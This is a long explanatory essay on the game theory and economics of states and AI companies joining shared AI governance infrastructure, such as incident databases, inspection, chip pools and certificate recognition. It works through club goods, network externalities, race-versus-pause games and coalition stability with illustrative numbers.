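# Network externalities and the incentive to join shared AI governance infrastructure

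## The choice between joining and staying out

Shared AI governance infrastructure consists of resources that states and AI companies use jointly to test, monitor, certify or give access to AI systems. A state might join by signing an agreement that lets foreign inspectors into its data centres, and a company by sending its test results to a common database. Membership has drawbacks as well as benefits, and the benefits usually depend on who else has joined, as with a database that contains only one company's results until others contribute.

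Incident reports are the plainest example. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss failures that never reached the press. Developers and governments could fill the gap by pooling their private records. Another example is inspection, in which a team visits a data centre and certifies how much computing power it holds. Actors can also share access to AI models or to computing power, such as a pool of chips on which members run large safety experiments. They can recognise each other's certificates too, so that a developer whose system passes a test in one member country need not repeat it in another.

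Rivals sometimes share safety technology and information. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, because both sides stood to gain from avoiding accidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several countries, draws a comparison with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete but still collaborate on safety information and standards.

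### Public goods and club goods

Economists classify goods by whether a supplier can exclude outsiders and whether one user's consumption leaves less for others. Nobody can exclude outsiders from a public good, and one actor's use does not diminish it. The idea goes back to Paul Samuelson's 1954 theory of public expenditure. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) still builds on it, using national defence and street lighting as examples. Members share a club good and can exclude outsiders from it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives international examples, with a stable climate as a public good and satellite networks as a club good. Ocean fish stocks are a common good, because anyone can fish them but each catch leaves less for others, and a cross-border oil reserve is a private good.

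The AI examples are different types of good, and some can change type. Incident reports are non-rival, meaning that one member's use of a report takes nothing from another's. They are a club good if members keep them within the group and a public good if members publish them. Recognition of certificates is also non-rival, and exclusion is easy because regulators can refuse a certificate from outside the group. Inspectors and chips are rival, since an inspector can be in only one data centre at a time and a chip running one member's experiment is unavailable to the others. Outsiders are easy to exclude from both, so in textbook terms these are private goods that a group owns together. Access to a model falls somewhere in between. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) classes large language models as quasi-public goods, because many people can use one at the same time but its owner can turn anyone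 away.

McNutt (1998) writes in *Public Goods & Club Goods*, "A public good that becomes excludable is a club good." The label depends on how access is arranged as much as on the good itself, so governments can make their test results a club good by restricting access to the database.

Members cannot keep the safety benefits to themselves, since an inspection that stops a dangerous project also protects people in countries that never signed anything. Blomquist and colleagues therefore expect too little investment in safety, because each company or state bears its own costs while the benefits spread to all. Enjoying those benefits without bearing the costs is free riding. Most real arrangements thus combine a club good, such as the certificate or the closed database, with a public good, lower risk, and the incentive to join depends heavily on the proportions. de Neufville (2021), in *Collective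 Action on Artificial Intelligence*, summarises a review he wrote with Seth Baum, which finds that individual and group interests are typically easy to align when a good is excludable and non-rival. This is encouraging for certificates but much less so for risk reduction, because non-members cannot be excluded from it.

In *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, the economist James Buchanan (1965) analysed how groups share excludable goods that fall between the purely private and purely public goods of Samuelson's theory. His central question was how many people should share. In his example, a swimming pool that no single person would pay for, each new member lowers everyone's dues but makes the pool more crowded. Suppose the pool costs 36 a year, and each member values it at 20, less 1 for every person in the club. One person alone would get 19 of value for 36 and would not build it. Six members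 each get 14 of value for dues of 6, a net gain of 8, which is the best they can do. A seventh would save each of them about 0.86 in dues but reduce the pool's value to each of them by 1. The club also chooses the size of the pool, and the Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) explains that it has to settle size and membership together, since a larger pool suits a larger membership. Without crowding, the best club has no upper limit, and Buchanan writes that for a pure public good "the all-inclusive club remains too small."

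According to Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, Samuelson expected people to understate how much they wanted a shared good and let others pay for it, so that only government could supply it. Buchanan thought people would often pay voluntarily, at least in small groups. There is no world government to make states pay for an AI agreement, so the voluntary case is the relevant one here.

New members of an AI agreement can improve the shared good itself, whereas extra members of the swimming pool help only by splitting the bill. For example, when a fifth country starts to recognise a certificate, the certificate becomes worth more to developers in the first four. This effect of one actor's joining on the value of membership to the others is called a network externality. It can also be negative, as when one more laboratory queues for shared chips that are already fully in use.

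### The joining condition

Take one actor and write k for the number of others that have joined. Membership is then worth V(k) to it, joining costs c, and staying out yields U(k), its outside payoff. The actor joins when

V(k) − c > U(k)

The cost c includes security risks as well as dues. Bucknall and colleagues list what a state might fear from technical cooperation with a rival: inspectors could learn about the hardware in a data centre and its vulnerabilities, a partner could hide a backdoor in software that both sides use, and tools for safety research could help the rival build more capable systems. A government that takes these risks seriously may face a large c even if membership is free.

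U(k) is what the actor would have now if it stayed out while k others were inside, not what it had before the club existed. A government that compares membership with its position before the club may turn down a club it would be better off joining, or feel grateful for one that has only made staying out worse.

The economist Thomas Schelling set up the problem in nearly this form in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He drew one curve for the payoff to joining and another for the payoff to staying out, both depending on how many others join. He used the letter k differently, for the smallest group that gains by joining even if nobody follows. His opening case was ice hockey, where players went without helmets because the other players did, though one of them told *Newsweek* that nobody would mind if the league forced helmets on everyone. This pattern is a Nash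 equilibrium, meaning that no actor would gain by changing its own choice alone, but an equilibrium can still be a bad outcome.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice depends on the outside payoff, U(k). There are ten actors, and k, the number of others who join, runs from 0 to 9. Membership is worth 2 for each other member, so V(k) = 2k, and joining costs 7. If all ten join, each gets 18 − 7 = 11, and if none do, each gets 0. Only U(k) changes from row to row.

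| Outside payoff | Gain from joining | Joining pays once | Payoff to a lone holdout | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises as fast as V: U(k) = 2k | −7 | never | 18 | nobody joins |
| Rises half as fast: U(k) = k | k − 7 | 8 others are in | 9 | nobody or everybody |
| Flat: U(k) = 0 | 2k − 7 | 4 others are in | 0 | nobody or everybody |
| Falls: U(k) = −k | 3k − 7 | 3 others are in | −9 | nobody or everybody |

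The outside payoff rises when safety spills over to non-members. In Schelling's whaling example, the more ships accept a quota, the more whales remain for a captain who does not. In the top row, an outsider gets everything a member gets and saves the 7, so nobody joins, although each of the ten would be better off by 11 if everybody did. This is the many-person version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has the same best choice whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all chosen differently. Full membership still holds when outsiders get only half the benefit, because a member has 11 and a deserter would have 9. An AI agreement therefore need not unravel just because safety is a public good. Whether it does depends on how fast V(k) rises compared with U(k), which has to be established empirically because the theory does not specify it.

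With a flat outside payoff, outsiders neither gain nor lose as the club grows. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, models a single AI developer's decision and fixes the payoff from staying out at zero. The value of membership grows with the share of the most advanced AI capacity that the scheme covers, reaching 0.80 at full coverage. Members lose 0.20 by following the rules and an expected 0.09 or so from penalties imposed by mistake, so an honest developer joins once coverage passes 36 per cent. These values are illustrative, like those in the table, but the pattern is general. Each outsider prefers to wait until membership reaches some critical mass, and then prefers to join. Such a game does not require coercion. Schelling observes that it may be enough for everybody to expect everybody else to make the right choice, but also that people can get stuck at the worse equilibrium,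 each waiting for the others to move.

The outside payoff falls when members take something away from those who stay out, for instance by refusing their certificates or cutting off their access to models or markets. In the bottom row, full membership is still worth 11, but a lone holdout now gets −9, and joining becomes better than staying out once three others have joined instead of four.

V(k) need not rise with k either. Suppose a place in a shared pool of chips is worth 14, minus 2 for every other user, while joining still costs 7 and staying out is worth nothing. The fourth member gains 1 by joining, but a fifth would lose 1, so membership stops at four. Some actors are then in and others out, and none wants to switch.

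The condition follows Schelling in treating actors as identical, so that only their number counts, but the entry of a country with several leading AI companies plainly matters more than the entry of one with none. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* avoids this problem by measuring coverage instead of the number of participants. The condition also treats k as given, which is a harder problem. Marciano reports that Buchanan thought people in large groups take the behaviour of others as part of the environment, while people in small groups consider how the others will respond. Only a few states and companies work at the frontier of AI. One of them might sensibly join even if this left it worse off at first, if it expects its own entry to bring in the rest. A calculation that holds k fixed would miss that reason.

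### Joining, complying and the common good

Whether joining benefits a member is a poor guide to whether members will then follow the rules or whether the result will be good for everyone. Arguments about AI agreements often conflate these three questions.

*The AI Regulator's Dilemma* separates joining from complying by letting a developer stay out, join honestly, or join and cheat in secret. In the baseline, honest membership beats both alternatives by 0.192. If the probability that a cheat is caught and penalised falls from 50 to 25 per cent, honest membership still beats staying out by 0.192 but falls short of cheating by 0.173. The developer then joins and breaks the rules, and the membership list looks the same as before. Expelling cheats is an awkward remedy. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on AI projects that communities run collectively, describes exclusion as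 the only sanction most current arrangements have, and as too blunt to sustain cooperation. Where V(k) rises with k, expulsion also harms the members who remain.

Every actor can choose to join and still end up worse off than if the club had never existed. This happens with the same ten actors and falling outside payoff, U(k) = −k, if membership is worth only half a point for every other member. Joining still pays once five others are in. With all ten inside, each has 4.5 − 7 = −2.5 and stays because leaving would mean −9, but without the club each would have 0. The joining condition does not reveal this entrapment, because each actor chose correctly at every step.

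A club can also serve its members well while harming others. Schelling remarks in a footnote that those who overcome their collective problem may be "racketeers enforcing a code of silence" or conspirators organising a monopoly. Even a benign club wastes a benefit when it shuts a country out of its test results, because one more reader of a safety report takes nothing away from the existing readers. McNutt draws the standard conclusion that the price of such a good should be zero, with no need to exclude anybody. But opening the database to all raises U(k) towards V(k), which is how the ten actors in the top row of the table ended up with nothing.

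## Benefits that no actor can obtain alone

A group has something to share out only if its members produce more together than apart. Game theorists measure this by the group's worth, v(S), the total payoff that the actors in a group S can secure by acting together. (This is a different quantity from V(k) in the joining condition.) As Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, sets out, a situation is superadditive if, for any two groups S and T with no members in common,

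v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T)

For a merger to create a benefit that two groups could not get separately, the merged group's total benefit must be larger than, not just equal to, the sum of their separate totals. This requires a link between the members, where one member's contribution raises what the others get from theirs or saves them from paying for the same thing twice. Two laboratories that already keep their own chips fully busy have no such link. If they pool the chips and then need a committee to divide up the time, their total benefit falls.

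### Pooled observations

Suppose three AI developers each have an independent 0.3 chance of noticing a certain type of failure, and learning of it is worth 10 to each developer. A developer working alone has an expected benefit of 3, so three working separately have a total of 9. If two share their reports, each has a 0.51 chance of learning of the failure, and their combined expected benefit is 10.2. If all three share, they all miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so each learns of it with probability 0.657, and their combined expected benefit is about 19.7.

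A developer could in principle reach a probability of 0.657 alone by running three times as many independent tests, so in this case pooling mainly saves money. Pooling does more when a single sighting looks like a fluke and only sightings at two different companies establish a pattern. One developer can then never establish the pattern alone, while two do so with probability 0.09 and three with probability 0.216.

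The figure of 0.657 depends on the developers noticing failures independently, which is doubtful for companies that train on similar data and run similar tests. Suppose half of all failure types are invisible to all three developers, and each independently notices the other half with probability 0.6. Each still notices 0.3 of failures overall, but together they notice only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) = 0.468. If their blind spots coincide exactly, together they notice 0.3, the same as one developer alone. If no two of them notice the same failures, they notice 0.9. A developer choosing partners should therefore consider how differently they test as well as how well. A foreign rival with different methods may be more useful than a domestic company with the same ones, provided that the rival reports truthfully.

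### Shared fixed costs

Some facilities, like Buchanan's swimming pool, are too expensive for one user but affordable for several. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, give the example of two families on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poorer one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. Neither family would buy a cable just for its own use. Together they would buy the good one and gain 48 − 32 = 16, or 8 each.

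In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) projected that by 2030 a single training run for the most advanced AI models could need a five-gigawatt data centre and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. This is part of his case for a joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies. He allows that the richest companies and states could still pay for this alone, so cost by itself is a weak reason for them to share.

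Even when everyone gains from sharing the cost, someone may prefer to wait. On the island, family A can refuse to contribute and leave family B to decide whether to buy a cable alone. B then buys the poorer cable, because it expects to sell A access afterwards for 10, half of what access is worth to A. B ends up with 20 − 25 + 10 = 5. A ends up with 10, more than the 8 it would have had as a partner. If both refuse, there is no cable and both get nothing.

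B can exclude A from the cable, but once the cable is in place, B would rather sell A access. Ellingsen and Paltseva show that if a club had to exclude outsiders permanently, everybody in their model would join at the start. If the club can sell access later, the outcome depends on how well outsiders bargain. With ten players and a fixed cost of 0.5, their formula gives a club of all ten if outsiders keep half the gain from late access. If outsiders keep two thirds, only five join and the quality of the shared good is a third lower. A state that expects to buy access to a finished testing facility on good terms has the same reason to let others build it.

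### Restraint that depends on a rival

A country that slows its own AI programme loses ground to its rivals, and may reduce the danger only a little if they continue. Whether an agreement can solve this problem depends on which game the countries are playing. It may be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building whatever the other does. Or it may be an assurance game, in which each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds, and both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. This game is usually called the stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone.

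*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, derives both games from one model. The first side to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, wins if it controls it. If it loses control, it causes a catastrophe for both sides. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. The table applies the model with payoffs of 1 for winning, −1 for losing, −9 for a catastrophe and 0 for a mutual pause.

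| Outcome for one side | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the rival pauses | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| It pauses, the rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |

If a country expects its rival to pause, it gains 0.5 by building when the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, but loses 1 when the chance is 20 per cent. Building becomes a losing choice once the chance passes W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a catastrophe. Here W is 1 and D is 9, so the threshold is 10 per cent.

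The post correctly points out that this threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race. But fear of losing still matters, because the more a country fears it, the more confident it must be that its rival will pause. With a 20 per cent risk and the payoffs in the table, a country does better to pause if it thinks the chance of its rival pausing is at least 44 per cent. If losing is worth −3 instead of −1, that minimum rises to 62 per cent. At a 12 per cent risk, which is just high enough to make this an assurance game, the minimum is about 81 per cent even with the original payoffs.

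Katzke and Futerman (2024) also reject the prisoner's dilemma and call the race a trust dilemma. They argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would bring decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. By contrast, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) does model the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that exactly one country is certain to develop AI that can replace human thinking at most tasks, so countries choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. They accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

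Much of this disagreement is about what governments believe and want. One reader of the forum post commented that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. If winning is worth 9 instead of 1 to such a leader, the threshold rises from 10 to 50 per cent.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that states can face either a race or an assurance game. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and they measure the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe victory, which is set at 1. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with moderate uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give a race when that harm is below about 0.76. Between 0.76 and about 2.2 the states are in an assurance game, and above 2.2 each would pause even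 if the other raced. With less uncertainty, the two thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9. They also describe a case in which the leader fears catastrophe enough to pause, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. Reassuring the laggard would not help in that case, because it is not racing out of fear.

### What inspection can add

In an assurance game, both sides already want the same outcome, and inspection can help by showing each that the other has paused. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, distinguishes verification, which provides information about what others are doing, from enforcement, which lowers the payoff from defecting. Inspection can do some of both if a country that detects cheating can respond in time.

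*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the choice between pausing and racing for a leading country and a follower six months behind. In its illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0.6 and the other gets 3.2, so without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, inspectors catch a secret advance with probability q, after which the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets 1.0. The average payoff from cheating is then 3.2 − 2.2q, which is no better than the 2.5 from pausing once q reaches about 32 per cent. Monitoring at that level reduces each country's payoff by 0.86 at the start of the pause, to 1.64, which is still well above the 1.0 from racing.

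Neither country could achieve this result alone. A country that pauses alone gets 0.6 and cannot inspect a rival that refuses entry. Giving up 0.86 is worthwhile only because the other country also pauses and allows inspections.

The result is fragile, though. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. It needs 12 months to draw level if it starts when the pause begins, but only 5.7 months if it starts two years in. By then inspectors have to detect it sooner, and each country's payoff net of monitoring falls to 0.70, below what it would get from racing. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Joint safety research, if inspectors can verify it, makes cooperation more valuable and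 extends the original 18.9 months to 25.5.

Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and the two countries cannot sustain an agreement at the original price. The level of monitoring that deters cheating still leaves a government that cheats with a 68 per cent chance of success. It works because a rational government would not try to cheat, so it may fail if a government misjudges its interests.

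A higher risk of catastrophe can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but it can also undermine the threat to end a pause if someone breaches it. In a version of Gan's model where a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach, so no amount of monitoring deters one. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause.

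*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is more optimistic, and estimates that a perceived catastrophe risk of 10 per cent could be enough to keep both sides in an agreement. This assumes that both value victory about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and that defecting first gives at most a 75 per cent chance of winning. The estimate depends mostly on the 75 per cent figure, which in turn depends on how much of a head start a cheating side could gain before anyone reacts.

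The security risks of joining may also lead governments to refuse inspection. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, observe that international nuclear inspection applies largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything similarly invasive. Inspectors can count explosives without making them less useful, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once the other side knows about it. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, so his numbers make the bargain look better than it would be for a government that worries about secrets.

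### One certificate, many markets

A regulator can certify a model for its own market, but the certificate is useful abroad only if foreign regulators accept it. Suppose three countries each have one developer, and every developer sells in all three. If no country accepts another's certificates, the developers need nine tests in total. They need seven if two of the countries accept each other's certificates, and three if all the countries do. A country cannot reduce its own developer's tests by acting alone, because accepting foreign certificates unilaterally spares only foreign developers a test.

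Mutual recognition saves countries from duplicating each other's tests, but some of that duplication is useful. If each country's test has an independent 0.3 probability of finding a dangerous flaw, the probability that at least one of three tests finds it is 0.657. The countries could put part of the saving into one better test, or let different laboratories examine different things.

Belfield proposes that an international agency certify national systems of AI regulation, and that states without certification be barred from importing advanced chips. One country could not create this incentive to seek certification if buyers had another supplier, so the certificate is worth most when every major exporter honours it. He notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, so only a few suppliers would have to agree.

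### Why a joint gain may not hold a group together

Suppose a testing facility costs 12 a year. It is worth 10 a year to each state that uses it when one or two states do, but crowding reduces this to 7 each when three share it. A single state would lose 2 by building the facility, so it does not build and its net benefit is 0. Two states together gain 20 − 12 = 8, and three gain 21 − 12 = 9. These net benefits are superadditive, meaning that merging separate groups never lowers their combined total, and the total is largest when all three states join.

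Suppose three states can gain 9 by cooperating, while any two can gain 8 without the third. An equal split of the 9 gives each state 3, but any two could leave and get 4 each. The third could then offer one of them 5 and keep 3, and the abandoned partner could outbid that offer in turn. No division of the 9 gives every pair a reason to stay. Each pair would have to receive at least 8, so the three pairs' shares would have to add up to at least 24. But each state belongs to two pairs, so those shares add up to twice the total, which is only 18.

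In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no smaller group can improve on by leaving, and here it is empty. Serrano reads an empty core as a sign of "strong instability". *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core* (Dehez and Pacini, 2024) gives the general condition under which a superadditive game with three players has a non-empty core, which is that the three pairs' combined worth is at most twice the worth of all three players together.

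If there is less crowding, so that the facility is worth 9 to each of three users, the full group gets 27 − 12 = 15. Twice this is 30, which exceeds 24. An equal split gives each state 5 and any pair 10, so no pair wants to leave for 8. Pairs stop gaining from leaving once the full group's total reaches 12, where the third state adds 4 to what two could get without it. In the crowded facility it added only 1. With the numbers used above, pooled reports and mutual recognition pass the test easily because the last member adds more to the total than the one before. Facilities that two members can already afford are more vulnerable to a pair leaving.

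The Shapley value instead pays each actor the average of what it adds across every order in which the group could form. In the crowded facility, a state adds 0 if it comes first, 8 if second and 1 if third, an average of 3. When the total is 15, it adds 0, 8 or 7, an average of 5. The rule is appealing as a fair one, but it does not guarantee stability. In the crowded facility, two states could leave and get 4 each instead of 3. Even among superadditive three-player games that have a core, Dehez and Pacini calculate that the Shapley value lies inside it in only 64 per cent of cases, if all combinations of pair values are equally likely.

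A group with an empty core will not necessarily collapse. Ellingsen and Paltseva cite a reply from Ronald Coase, the economist whose theorem they criticise, that a theory which makes no prediction has not predicted failure. States may stay because renegotiation is slow, or because a state that leaves one agreement will find it hard to join the next.

A core that exists can be misleading too. Serrano warns that the basic model assumes outsiders cannot affect what a group achieves. The model also leaves out what a group does for outsiders. Suppose a state that leaves the group worth 15 gets 6 from the safety the other two continue to provide. It would leave, because 6 is more than its share of 5, although the calculation above put its outside payoff at 0.

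### When one actor is dominant

Perhaps one country or company is so far ahead that it can supply most of these benefits itself. Serrano's example of a parliament shows what this would mean for everyone else. One party has 90 of 100 seats, five parties have two each, and laws need 51 votes, so a coalition is worth 1 if it includes the large party and 0 otherwise. Both the core and the Shapley value give the large party everything, because the small ones add nothing to any coalition. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a comparable position in AI is "perhaps not unlikely", whether through economies of scale, a growing technological lead or an advantage that its holder makes permanent.

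The objection is convincing for fixed costs, since an actor that can pay for a facility does not need partners to fund it. It also carries some weight for pooled observations. If a dominant developer notices 60 per cent of failures and two smaller ones each independently notice 10 per cent, pooling raises the share known to all three to only 67.6 per cent. The smaller developers gain far more than the large one, which could reasonably demand something else in return.

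A country with a dominant lead has time to pause. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent when both countries race and 29 per cent when the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research. If both countries pause for 12 months, the chance is only slightly lower, at 27 per cent. The leader could pause for longer if it protected its research better. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader would allow a pause of about 15 months and reduce the risk to 18 per cent.

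Beyond that point, the leader needs its rival to pause too. A mutual pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7 per cent, but the leader would be overtaken if it waited that long alone. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes. If the follower instead carries on after the leader has finished, the risk after the same pause is 79 per cent, so even a very dominant country has reason to care how its rival develops AI.

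A dominant actor also cannot directly control whether other countries recognize its certificate, although a country with a large enough market might persuade them to adopt it. How much the dominant actor must concede depends on whether it has a competitor. In another of Serrano's parliaments, two parties hold 48 seats each and four hold one each. The Shapley value gives each large party 0.3 and each one-seat party 0.1. The small parties get far more than their share of the seats because each large party needs their support to defeat the other.

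## How the value of joining grows with membership

Most of the joint gains from shared infrastructure arrive only after several actors have joined, so an actor deciding today must guess how many others will follow. Economists developed the theory of this problem for consumer products. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguishes several ways in which one buyer's purchase benefits another. A direct network externality comes from the connection itself, as when a telephone becomes more useful because another household gets one. An indirect externality works through a third party. Someone who buys a personal computer benefits if others buy the same type, because programmers then write more software for it. After-sales service has a similar effect. Foreign car makers sold less at first because buyers knew the makers' service networks were thin.

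Each new country that recognizes a certificate adds directly to its value, just as each new subscriber makes a telephone more useful. Membership improves inspection indirectly, much as a computer becomes more useful when its popularity leads firms to write software for it. A larger membership gives specialist firms a reason to train inspectors and write testing software. These firms are outside the agreement and their work takes time, so a founding member may wait years for benefits that a later member gets at once.

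The number of members is only a rough guide to the benefits of joining. Shy's *A Short Survey of Network Economics* (2010) counts n(n − 1)/2 possible connections among n telephone subscribers, so an eleventh subscriber adds ten to the existing 45. But he notes that for some services only connections within a local group matter. Likewise, two countries whose developers never sell in each other's markets gain little by recognising each other's certificates.

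### Self-fulfilling expectations

In a simple example, ten identical developers are deciding whether to join a shared testing scheme. Joining costs 4, each other member adds 1 to the value of membership, and staying out is worth 0. In the notation of the joining condition, V(k) = k, c = 4 and U(k) = 0. A developer that joins alone loses 4, one that joins four others breaks even, and one that joins five others gains 1. If all ten join, each gains 9 − 4 = 5.

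As in the earlier game with a flat outside payoff, "none join" and "all join" are both equilibria. Each comes about if everybody expects it, but other expectations would turn out to be wrong. For example, if developers expected seven members, all ten would join.

In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers form expectations about the size of each seller's network, sellers choose how much to produce, and an outcome is an equilibrium only if the expectations prove correct. Even with this requirement, the same costs and tastes can produce a market with one seller or several, and a seller can dominate simply because buyers expect it to.

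The critical mass in the ten-developer example is five. At that size members only break even, but every outsider would gain 1 by joining, so membership keeps growing. With four members, each loses 1 and wants to leave.

Real actors differ in how much they want to join, and Shy describes a telephone model by Jeffrey Rohlfs that allows for this. In an example with 100 potential subscribers, each values the service at the number of subscribers multiplied by a factor that falls evenly from 1 for the keenest to 0 for the least keen. At a fee of 16, the critical mass is 20, because the twentieth person values a network of 20 at 0.8 × 20 = 16. Beyond that point, membership grows to 80, where the eightieth person values the network at 0.2 × 80 = 16, and the other 20 never subscribe. Cutting the fee to 9 halves the critical mass to 10 and raises final membership to 90. A cheaper scheme is therefore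 easier to start and ends up larger.

There is good evidence of network externalities in commercial markets. Among the studies that Shy surveys, Brynjolfsson and Kemerer found that a software package with 1 per cent more existing users had a price about 0.75 per cent higher. Economides and Himmelberg attributed the surge in American demand for fax machines in the late 1980s largely to past and expected growth in the number of users. Gowrisankaran and Stavins concluded that network externalities left the Federal Reserve's automated payment system underused. The payment system is the closest parallel to AI governance because it is shared. But banks don't have to admit a rival's inspectors to join a payment system, so these studies are limited evidence of how strongly states would respond.

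### Excess inertia

The ten developers might do better if they decided in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones had done. Suppose the first four refuse. The fifth can work out that if it joins, the remaining five will too, so it would get 5 − 4 = 1. The earlier developers can reason the same way, so the first one joins, the other nine follow, and each gets 5.

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) whether an industry could get stuck with an inferior standard. If firms have identical preferences and complete information, they all switch to the better one. With incomplete information, firms may keep the old standard even when they would all gain from switching, which Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia.

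Suppose two developers could adopt a common format for incident reports. Each has a 50 per cent chance of being willing to adopt it, and neither knows whether the other is willing. A willing developer gains 2 if both adopt the format and loses 3 if it adopts alone. It would adopt if the other went first, but its expected gain from going first is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. So neither goes first, even when both are willing and each would have gained 2. Going first is worthwhile only if the chance that the other is willing exceeds 60 per cent.

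Two developers who are both willing to join could tell each other so. But Farrell and Saloner found that communication makes inertia worse when preferences differ. A government that would reluctantly have followed its rival into a scheme may be able to keep the rival out by announcing its opposition first.

A delay between early and later joiners can discourage joining even when everyone's preferences are known. Narita and Wagner (2017), in *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements*, model frontrunner countries that can adopt a clean technology now and followers that can adopt it only later. In the running example, suppose that the costs and benefits are annual and that three developers are ready this year and seven next year. If the three join and cannot withdraw, each loses 2 in the first year. In the second year, each gains 5 if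 the rest follow and loses another 2 if nobody does. Joining is worthwhile only if they think the chance that the rest will follow is above four in seven, or about 57 per cent. The followers also have to coordinate, because a lone follower would lose 1.

Narita and Wagner suggest that long-term targets, such as the two-degree limit on global warming, help by giving countries a common expectation. That seems right, but a target works only if governments believe it, and Narita and Wagner observe that uncertainty about future elections makes long commitments difficult.

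Theory can sometimes predict which equilibrium will occur. *The Global Climate Game* (Heijmans, 2022) models countries that each have a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the benefits of renewable energy. A country whose estimate is on the borderline cannot tell whether the others' estimates are higher or lower, so it treats every possible number of other adopters as equally likely. It adopts if its average gain across these possibilities is positive.

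In the running example, a developer's gain from joining rises from −4 with no other members to 5 with nine others. The average is 0.5, so all ten join. If joining cost 5 instead of 4, the average would be −0.5 and nobody would join, although full membership would still be worth 4 to each developer. The same failure occurs at any cost between 4.5 and 9. This prediction assumes a long chain of reasoning about what others believe, which may be more than governments will do. Still, a modest gain from full membership plausibly won't persuade actors who could lose heavily by joining alone.

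### Tipping sets

A promoter may need to persuade only some of the participants. *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2012) defines a tipping set as a smallest group whose joining leads all the others to join. In the running example, any five developers form a tipping set. They would break even if nobody followed, so they risk little by joining together. Six would gain even without followers, so six is the critical number in Schelling's sense.

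In Heal and Kunreuther's climate model, members and non-members benefit equally from lower emissions, so only costs affect the decision to join. They show that a tipping set exists if the cost of joining falls as membership grows, while the cost of not joining stays constant or rises and eventually exceeds the cost of joining. Joining gets cheaper if members share the expense of new technology and face fewer competitors outside the agreement. Countries that stay out may face tariffs or lose influence.

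The ten developers meet these conditions if the benefits of membership are subtracted from its cost. The net cost of joining is then 4 − k, while staying out costs nothing, so joining is better once k exceeds 4. The conditions are also plausible for AI rules that slow developers down, since such rules do less harm to a developer whose competitors follow them too. It is harder to know whether the cost falls far enough. Heal and Kunreuther cite leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals as cases where a single first mover was enough, but they note that the European Union's climate policies had not led everyone else to follow.

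In one published example, ten agents are numbered from 1 to 10. Agent i gets 0.91i by staying out, while a member gets 1 for every other member. The example has a slip as printed, because full membership is not an equilibrium. Even when everybody else has joined, agent 10 gets 9.1 by staying out and only 9 by joining. Changing the outside payoff to 0.85i fixes this, since agent 10 then gets 8.5 by staying out.

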